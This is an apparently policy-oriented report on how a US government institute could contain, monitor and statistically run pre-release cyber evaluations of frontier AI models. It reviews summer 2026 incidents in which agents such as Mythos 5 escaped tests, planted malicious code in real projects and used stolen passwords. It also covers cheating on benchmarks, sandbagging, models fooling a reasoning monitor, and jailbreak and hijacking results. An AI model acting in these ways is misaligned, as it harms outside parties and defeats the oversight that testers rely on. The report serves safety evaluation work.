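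Mythos 5 went outside the test in about one run in five, but that is an unreliable estimate of how often it would do so again. A single agent took most of the actions during one long effort. The runs were also not independent, because an agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used them.

The agents tried to plant malicious code in a software project and to trick people into running such code. A few actions had limited effects outside the test, though UK AISI found no resulting harm. It acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

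The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The shutdown worked well but was up to three days late because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

A mistake in the instructions for some runs was part of the cause, because it led agents to believe they could solve the task only by going outside it. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

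A warning might not have prevented the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic separately replayed the original run from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

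Mythos 5 was the worst case, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. Excluding one model would therefore not make a test site safe. UK AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and worked on its security with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and changes to how staff design tests and their environments, including checking that the agent can solve each task by the intended route. Most testing resumed that week, about two months after the incident. Staff also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's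 Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

A two-month pause would hurt the US institute more than it hurt UK AISI. The institute has only a few hackers, and a model that arrived during the pause could be on sale before they returned to work.

### Closing the network

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists the US government's ten voluntary practices from October. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The guidance is for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the institute fits that description.

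Under the guidance, operators should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, use each test environment only once. If the agent needs a network, it should reach only approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor.

A government site should go further and have no live internet access by default. The best evidence for this comes from four other incidents, involving seven test runs, that Anthropic investigated. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a stolen password to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments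 had been isolated as intended.

Someone could have caught the error by trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox before the test began. Time pressure makes such checks easy to skip. Irregular, an outside evaluator whose test environments were involved in some of the summer's incidents, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically completes evaluations in 48 to 72 hours. The institute should keep its environments built and checked between tests, so that staff don't skip the safety checks when a model arrives late.

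Cutting off the internet makes a hacking test less realistic, because real attackers can download tools and look things up. Testers can restore much of the realism by storing copies of common tools and reference material inside the closed network. If a test still needs a live connection, a senior manager who isn't running the test should approve the connection in writing, and someone should watch the whole run.

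Gateways can also fail. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that in OpenAI's own incident, agents got out of an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied them with software packages. When testing the models that are best at hacking, the institute should load the tools in advance and cut the connection completely.

### Watching the agent and stopping it

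The summer's incidents had different causes, but in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research calls UK AISI's experiment reasonable practice but agrees that purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start.

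Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its earlier incidents. Live monitors that can block an action reliably caught the behavior. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A test site should therefore judge an agent first by its actions and network traffic, and treat its explanations as extra evidence.

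National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* details the guidance, under which operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and keep the logs where the agent can't access them. They should also plant "canaries," decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses something off-limits. Before a test, staff should attack their own monitors to check that they work.

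The same guidance calls for automatic shutdown of the affected run and a pause for similar agents. These steps can't wait for a committee's approval because agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, as participants warned at NIST's May workshop, according to MeriTalk. The site should also stop a test when a monitor fails, so that an agent doesn't run unwatched, as happened at UK AISI for three days. When the model is running on a developer's machines, the developer also needs a way to cut it off, and both sides need a contact who will answer at night.

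After a shutdown, staff should save the logs and the test environment before repairing anything. They should then replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. Before testing resumes, a senior official should accept the remaining risk in writing.

Good records also help testers find incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR's investigation. It then widened the search to 481 million records. SC Media recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt" so that testers can identify months later which runs used a faulty setup. For each run, the institute would need to record the model version, the network settings and who approved them.

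Developers may also come to require good containment before they share their models. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### Reporting an incident and paying for the damage

The guidance uses the term "control incident" for a significant breach in which an AI agent exceeds its limits without being instructed to. The term covers cases that ordinary incident rules miss, because those rules treat a computer system as the victim of an attack, while in a control incident the AI system is the source.

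The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. But in the British tests, later agents followed instructions that an earlier agent had left, and the guidance doesn't make clear whether the earlier agent counts as an attacker. NIST should clarify this when it revises its general incident-response guide, because a company could otherwise use the exception to avoid reporting.

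In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticizes the guidance more broadly for addressing only the organizations running the agents. By the executive's account, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The guidance does tell organizations to notify affected parties, but it is voluntary and sets no fixed deadline, so a company that is slow to notify them breaks no rule. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened. UK AISI published an account of its own incident a week after discovering it, and had already told GitHub by then.

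The US institute should set itself a deadline for reporting security incidents. A Senate bill would require large Pentagon AI suppliers to report them within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA, and the same limit would suit a government tester. The guidance directs voluntary reports to the institute and the NSA, so if one of the institute's own tests went wrong, it would be reporting partly to itself. It should therefore also notify CISA, the Commerce Department's inspector general and the developer.

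The incidents have raised questions about liability, as The Record notes, and the law offers only limited help to people harmed by a government tester. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people harmed by a federal employee's negligence seek money from the government, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgment and doesn't cover independent contractors. If one of the institute's tests damaged a business, the government might argue that allowing internet access was a policy judgment, or that a contractor was to blame.

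Martin argues that UK AISI was responsible for the agents it ran, even though other organizations had built the models, because the operation was its own. The same principle should apply in the United States, because the institute chooses the network, instructions and monitoring. It should be responsible to outsiders for what happens, then recover the cost from any contractor or developer that caused the failure. Its agreements should specify when a developer has to pay, for example if it supplied the wrong version of a model or concealed a known problem. Congress would probably have to create a way to compensate victims whose claims existing law excludes.

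## Designing and running a test before release

The June order allows 30 days, which is enough time for one careful test if the tasks already exist, but not if the testers still have to write them.

Suppose the US institute wants to know whether a new model could take over a small hospital's computer network without human help. It has six people, 50 short hacking tasks and a cyber range that imitates the hospital. A workable timetable would be:

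| Days | Work | Common failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | State the question, the method of analysis and the score that would cause concern | A vague question | People argue afterward about what the score means |
| 3–5 | Choose the tasks, check that each one works, connect the model | A broken task | Every model fails it, or agents look for ways around it |
| 4–7 | Run an earlier model on the same tasks | Unequal conditions | The gap changes when both models get the same tools and budget |
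| 6–12 | Find the new model's best performance, using practice tasks | Giving up too early | Scores are still rising when the budget runs out |
| 13–19 | Run the scored tasks and the range | Counting crashes and refusals as inability | Many runs end early or with the same message |
| 14–23 | Read the transcripts, the full records of what the agent wrote and did | Counting cheating as success | Solutions are oddly short or differ from the intended ones |
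| 22–26 | Analyze the results and repeat doubtful runs | False precision | Dropping a few tasks reverses the ranking |
| 27–30 | Report to the developer and officials | A late warning | The developer has no time to change anything |

The steps overlap because staff can read the first transcripts while later runs continue. If they find something serious, they should tell the developer that day rather than wait for the report.

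Testers often get less time. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If it has only a few days, the US institute should drop whole subjects before it shortens the elicitation or the reading, because a hurried test of everything would produce scores that nobody could interpret.

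### Choosing the harm and writing the tasks

"Hacking ability" is too broad to test. A usable question specifies the attacker, the target and the damage. Testers should also write down what score would worry them before they see any results, because it is easy to change that threshold afterward without meaning to.

Written questions take the fewest resources of any kind of task, and a computer can grade hundreds of them in an afternoon, but they measure knowledge more than the ability to carry out an attack. A short practical task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. A range tests the whole attack, but each run takes hours and gives one result, and if an agent gets stuck on the third step, testers learn nothing about the fourth. The hospital test uses both short tasks and a range so that testers can measure skills the agent never reaches on the range and also see whether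 it can carry out a whole attack.

Every task needs a starting point, a goal that software can check, a set of rules and a known solution. Someone other than its author should then solve it by the intended route. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British AISI, describes a task that a setup mistake had made impossible. The agent kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

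Experts' estimates of difficulty are a poor guide to how hard tasks are for models. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the February 2026 statistical guide NIST AI 800-3, describes tests of 22 frontier models on difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Hacking tests can have the same problem. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent of the challenges labeled "Hard" and 14 percent of those labeled "Easy." The institute should sort its tasks by how earlier models performed on them.

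### Withholding the test data

A model can do well on a public test because it saw the answers in training or because it looks them up during the test. CAISI's *Background* reports that Scale AI, an outside evaluator, caught models searching for the answers online. When Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent.

The usual way to stop developers from training on test tasks is to keep the tasks secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a program that does this, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes standardized, independent evaluations on "blind datasets," which developers don't see beforehand. The program belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division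 rather than the US institute, but the institute could use it to test ordinary capabilities and keep its weapons and hacking tasks on its own computers.

Secret tasks become less reliable with use, because a company that hosts the model can usually record the prompts. The institute should therefore divide its collection. It could publish a few tasks so that outsiders can judge their quality, withhold most of the others for regular use, and keep a small reserve that it uses only once. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on withheld ones of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the public ones.

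### A baseline for the score

A score of 60 percent means little unless testers know what a person or an older model would score. UK AISI used human experts as its baseline in 2024, when it wrote more than 600 private questions on biology and chemistry. The experts could search the web and had up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Three of the five models did about as well as the experts.

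The meaning of a human baseline depends on who attempts the tasks. Experts' results show whether the model could replace scarce skill, while beginners' results show how much it would add to what an ordinary attacker can do. Either baseline takes too long to collect during the 30 days and can be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports paying people about $13 for each unfamiliar computer game they attempted, before bonuses. Three professional hackers spending four hours on each of 50 tasks at $150 an hour would cost $90,000. The institute should collect the baseline once, when it builds the tasks, and reuse it.

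During the test, it is better to compare the new model with a strong model already on sale, because the release decision depends partly on what the new model adds. Testers must run the older model again under the same conditions as the new one. If they reuse a score from six months earlier, when they allowed less computing, some of the apparent progress will come from the extra computing rather than the new model.

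### Getting the best performance

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A success shows that the model can do the task, but after a failure, testers can't tell whether the model is unable to do it or only lacked the right tool or enough time.

The reasoning setting and the test setup can greatly change a model's score. In one ARC Prize setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at a low reasoning setting and 62.7 percent at the highest. In another setup, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting. Using less reasoning doesn't always save money. In the first setup, the low setting cost about $38,000 and the highest about $26,000.

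Testers usually limit how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each run may use. These limits especially affect results on long tasks. UK AISI has found that raising them changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve, and how fast AI seems to be improving. Fixed limits are most likely to understate the capabilities of the newest models, which can make good use of longer runs.

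*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest run cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at the same price per token. With a limit of 10 million tokens, every successful run would probably have failed.

In the hospital test, engineers would spend a week trying different prompts, tools, reasoning settings and token budgets. They should use separate practice tasks, because tuning the instructions to the scored tasks would inflate the model's score. A simple method is to keep multiplying the token budget until the score levels off. Suppose the model solves 30 percent of the practice tasks with 5 million tokens, 45 percent with 20 million and 58 percent with 80 million. The score is still rising, so the testers haven't found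 the model's limit and should report that it can solve at least 58 percent with 80 million tokens.

Testers should count refusals separately. If a reduced-safeguard model still declines a fifth of the tasks, they should ask the developer for one that refuses less. They should freeze the setup on day 12, because results from before and after a later change would not be comparable.

### How many tasks and how many runs

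The numbers in the next few paragraphs are illustrative. Suppose the model tries each of the 50 tasks once and solves 30. Its score is 60 percent, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 percent, so this test can't distinguish a model that is fairly weak at hacking from one that is fairly good at it.

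Running the same 50 tasks again helps less than people expect. Part of the uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency, and repeats average that out. The rest comes from the tasks, because a different 50 would have been somewhat easier or harder, and no number of repeats changes which tasks the testers chose. If two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between tasks, the errors look like this:

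| Design | Total runs | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 50 | 6.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 50 tasks, ten times each | 500 | 5.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 200 tasks, once each | 200 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |

Ten times as many runs barely improve the estimate for tasks of this kind, while four times as many tasks halve the error.

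NIST AI 800-3 calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy." It recommends that testers say which one they are estimating, use a calculation that fits it, and disclose their assumptions. Officials usually need the generalized figure because an attacker won't stick to the institute's 50 tasks. That figure still covers only tasks like the ones in the test, so if all 50 involve Windows computers, it doesn't apply to hospital equipment that runs a different operating system.

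NIST also demonstrates a more efficient method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty determine the odds of success, and the method estimates both from all the results at once. On three common benchmarks, it gave scores similar to simple averages, with narrower margins of error. But it requires more assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across tasks, which are hard to check with only 50 tasks. The institute should publish the simple average alongside this method's estimate.

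Testers can also use the method to allocate their remaining runs. The models NIST examined averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their answers to a given question varied more between attempts on the logic test. Another tester could therefore learn more by adding new table questions and repeating the logic questions more times.

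Small samples are a particular problem in tests on ranges. In May, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, an earlier UK AISI range, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for its predecessor, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favor about 18 percent of the time.

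Rare failures are hard to detect. Suppose testers attack a model's safeguards 300 times and never get through. The safeguards could still fail about 1 percent of the time, because at that rate they would block all 300 attempts about one time in twenty. A million attempts by the public would then succeed about 10,000 times. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so 300 small variations on the same ten prompts provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones.

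### Stopping once the estimate is good enough

UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends testing when further runs stop adding information. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool updates its estimate of the score after each run, along with a range that probably contains the true value. It stops repeating a task, or running a group of tasks, when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the runs continue to the planned end. The tasks must come in random order, because starting with the easy ones would skew the estimate.

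Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* tested the method on a design with 200 questions, each run ten times. The method cut the 2,000 planned runs by 57 to 97 percent without changing the overall conclusions. But those trials used public benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and writing, not day-long hacking runs. AISI expects the method to save fewer runs when testers plan only a few.

Stopping early is risky when success is rare, because a single success may be what the testers are looking for. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1 percent. In the hospital test, the institute could use it for the short tasks and put the saved computing into longer runs on the range. The institute should first try the tool's "shadow mode," which reports what it would have skipped while the full test continues. Whatever the method, the testers must fix the stopping rule in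 advance, because someone who stops when the score looks right will tend to find what they expected.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can pass a task without having the skill the task was meant to measure. In 2025 the US institute, then called CAISI, searched its old transcripts for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what testers intend to measure and how they built the task. An agent can cheat in this sense without breaking a stated rule or intending to deceive anyone.

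| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of transcripts with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | Found answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Looked up later, corrected versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only satisfied the grader | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, known security flaws | Crashed the server by flooding it instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

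These figures are minimums, since the search may have missed cases. The CVE-Bench average also doesn't show how uneven the problem was. CAISI used only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in particular ones. In a set that small, three faulty tasks could add as much as 20 points to a model's score. CAISI kept part of its version of CVE-Bench private and models still found these loopholes, so withholding tasks doesn't protect against a poorly designed grader.

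Failed attempts were much more common. Every model examined tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct.

UK AISI looked for attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, and found them in every model it examined. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure isn't comparable with the American ones, which count only successes. UK AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating, but an earlier study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers, which used tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, found that more capable models generally cheated more.

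Testers have to check what the agent did, because asking the model about cheating isn't enough. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

If the new model tried each task in the hospital test five times, it would produce 250 transcripts. At a 60 percent success rate, 150 would record successes. Reading each of those for half an hour would take 75 hours, or about a week for two people, so the timetable allows ten days for reading. The other 100 transcripts and those from the earlier model need at least an automated check.

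CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the institute automated part of this work. Several AI models read each transcript along with the intended solution, the original score, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10 and pointed to the relevant messages. The institute averaged the scores, and people checked every successful case. It began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, because staff can discard false alarms but never see the cases the software misses.

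Preventing cheating on a test takes less work than detecting it afterward. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the institute now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to software installation and approved sites. It has also rewritten its instructions to agents. The old CVE-Bench prompt banned outside information so broadly that it ruled out reading the target's source code, which real researchers do. The new prompt allows agents to read the source code, forbids looking up details of the flaw, and states that crashing the server some other way counts as a failure. Graders can also add checks hidden from the agent.

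Testers then have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the agent might have succeeded without cheating. Ideally, testers should close the loophole and run the task again. If there is no time, they should report both scores. Too much cheating can ruin a test, and UK AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

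A model that stays within its limits in one test may not do so in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. UK AISI later ran its own simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be correct because the situations differed. The institute should test for this behavior in several settings before it reports that a model stays within its limits.

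### Models that recognize a test

An agent that works out it is in a test may behave differently. It might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so that a dangerous model looks weak. If it thinks nobody can get hurt, it might also do things it would otherwise avoid, as Mythos 5 often did in the British replays of July's incident. When UK AISI first reported that incident, it couldn't say when the agents had realized they were acting on the real internet.

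Agents can learn a lot from their surroundings. In April, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite staff precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Testers should therefore remove from the simulated hospital any names, addresses and dates that give away the test, and add ordinary files such as old emails and half-finished documents. They can also run the same tasks in two versions, one that is obviously an exercise and one that looks like real work. If the model scores 60 percent on the obvious exercise and 75 percent on the realistic version, it may be holding back when it recognizes a test, although the changes may also have made the tasks easier.

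A model may also be sandbagging if it fails easy tasks but solves hard ones, or if it does worse than its predecessor. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. When these signs are strong, the institute should ask to fine-tune the model on correct answers and see whether its score jumps. The institute should not report a low score as reassuring until it has explained the signs.

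### From the runs to a finding

By day 22 the testers have a score, an interval and a list of doubtful runs. They should first compare the result with the threshold they wrote down on day 2, then check how much it changes when they leave out each task in turn or score the cheating runs the other way. If a small change moves the result across the threshold, they should report the test as inconclusive.

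Officials often need to know how likely a model is to succeed at least once, or every time, rather than its average success rate. A model that breaks into the hospital in 20 percent of attempts would succeed at least once in ten tries 89 percent of the time, if the tries are independent and the hospital doesn't notice the earlier ones. A 20 percent success rate is therefore high for an attacker who can keep trying, but too low for a hospital that wants to use the same model to repair its network. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, argues that accuracy alone is insufficient and that testers should treat reliability as a separate objective.

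That paper responds to NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as a way to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took public comments on it until 31 March. Someone repeating the hospital test would need to know the model version, the tools and token budget, the number of tasks and repeats, the stopping rule, and how the testers handled refusals and cheating. The developer should get a day or two to correct factual mistakes in the report but should have no say over the conclusions.

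### Five months to build, solved on first use

UK AISI's experience with Zero Energy shows how quickly even a very hard test can lose its value. Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and agents have to obtain the password data of an administrator in the company's research network. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps and deliberately planted no way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

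On 1 December the British institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and "it was solved the first time we used it," the institute said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A model had first completed The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended range, only in April.

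Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence, though compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. However, a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no passwords. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but not whether they could have got in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage, so the comparison between the models should still be valid.

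UK AISI's own review had missed the error. The US institute could catch a similar error by listing everything the agent should be able to reach from its starting machine, then having someone try to reach everything else.

The test was also easier than a real attack because it had no human or AI defenders, one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that many real companies' networks may be less secure than the test network, which would make the test harder in at least that respect.

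Building the range cost far more than running the test. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost about $2,000. If five people worked on the range for five months, at IFP's average of $350,000 per person per year, it cost about $730,000, more than 350 times as much as those runs. The runs would have taken nearly eight days one after another, so UK AISI must have run several at once to finish in four.

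On the same assumptions, three new ranges a year would cost about $2.2 million, so hacking tests alone would take more than a fifth of the US institute's present budget. The work would also occupy six or seven people full-time, far more than the two hacking specialists NIST has requested. The institute should treat new tests as a permanent cost and start each one before models have solved the previous one.

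Testers can also keep a test useful for longer. UK AISI plans a version of its Zero Energy cyber range with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Later versions could add defenders and switch on protections that the current version lacks, which should cost much less than building a new range. Testers can also compare models by time and cost when every run succeeds. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for its successor.

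A test with several levels of difficulty gives more warning than a single hard one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so that test can no longer detect a higher success rate. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's graded test, the same model solved 63 percent of the "Easy" challenges, 39 percent of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The institute should always keep a top level that no current model can solve. It should start building a new top level when models solve about half of the level below the current one, because construction takes five months and waiting for the first success at the top would be too late.

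## Judging the tests the institute has published

By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published full results for only five. Two covered American models, both in 2024, and three covered Chinese developers' models. It published two more on Chinese models in July, and NIST's list of AI news showed nothing newer in mid-November. Outsiders can therefore judge about one test in eight, and not a random one. (In late 2024 the institute also tried out three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with its British and Singaporean counterparts. That was practice in testing together, according to NIST, and the partners thought some of the benchmarks were already too easy.)

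### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, December 2024). Each institute ran its own tasks on each new model and on models already on sale, and both developers got early findings before release. In the hacking rows below, a model succeeds if it solves a task at least once in ten tries.

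| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, beginner level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

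o1's ten-point lead on the American hacking test comes from four tasks. It solved 18 of the 40, including every task that any other model solved, and the next-best models solved 14. If o1 and one of those models were equally good, all four tasks on which they differed would favor o1 one time in 16. The institute gave a standard error of about 8 points for each score, so a careful reader could see that the lead was uncertain.

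The published margins leave out other uncertainty. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57 percent at improving machine-learning models in November. In December it was one of the comparison models, none of which scored above 49 percent. On the British apprentice-level tasks, its score rose from 5 of 14 to 6 of 13. Changes to the tasks, the scoring or the agent software probably explain both shifts. The o1 report also gives two different figures for o1 on the apprentice-level tasks. The lower figure, 36 percent, is probably a mistake, because no whole number of successes on 13 tasks gives that percentage.

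Both institutes acknowledged that elicitation was unequal. They tuned their agents to Sonnet to avoid underrating it, which is sensible in a safety test but makes the rankings unreliable. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so testers had to add ways for it to recover from errors. The American hacking runs also stopped after 100 messages, when o1 was still solving new challenges and the other models had mostly leveled off.

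The biology tests were the furthest removed from the harm they were meant to help assess. The US institute used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on ordinary laboratory work such as interpreting DNA sequences and correcting protocols. With software tools, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on the sequence questions, but it was well behind them on three of the other four sets. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* said the results raised "alarming questions". The biology scores can't support that, because the questions left out weapons knowledge. The multiple-choice format also inflated the models' scores. When testers removed the answer choices from some of the sequence questions for the o1 report, scores generally fell.

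The group's alarm about Sonnet's safeguards was better founded. When the American testers made harmful requests directly, 98 percent of the answers got the lowest of five grades for helpfulness. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half got one of the top two grades. A British attack written for the older Sonnet worked on 77.8 percent of one set of harmful requests on the first try and on 97.8 percent within five tries. These tests copied what an attacker would do, although most of the grading didn't check whether the answers were correct. US AISI and UK AISI's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, doesn't mention Anthropic making any changes in response.

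Most of the American tests used public tasks, so an outsider could repeat them, but the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The British kept 32 of their 47 hacking tasks private, so models are less likely to have seen those answers, but outsiders can't repeat those tests. For o1, specialists from the NSA and CISA also read the hacking transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were, a review that a private evaluator could not easily have arranged.

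### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The institute published nothing comparable for the next nine months, until it released its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In December CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The scores below are in percent and include gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

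| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench, known security flaws | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |

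GPT-5 was far ahead in hacking and barely ahead in general knowledge. But the American open-weight model scored below both Chinese ones on three of the five benchmarks, so part of the gap is between closed and open models rather than between countries. The CVE-Bench scores are the least trustworthy because the benchmark has few tasks and agents found loopholes in them.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, its most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. This test measures the harm itself, or a close imitation of it, which makes it the best-designed test in the report. But NIST's summary gives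 only the ratio, and a company deciding whether to use the model needs the actual rates, which could be 1 and 12 percent or 5 and 60 percent.

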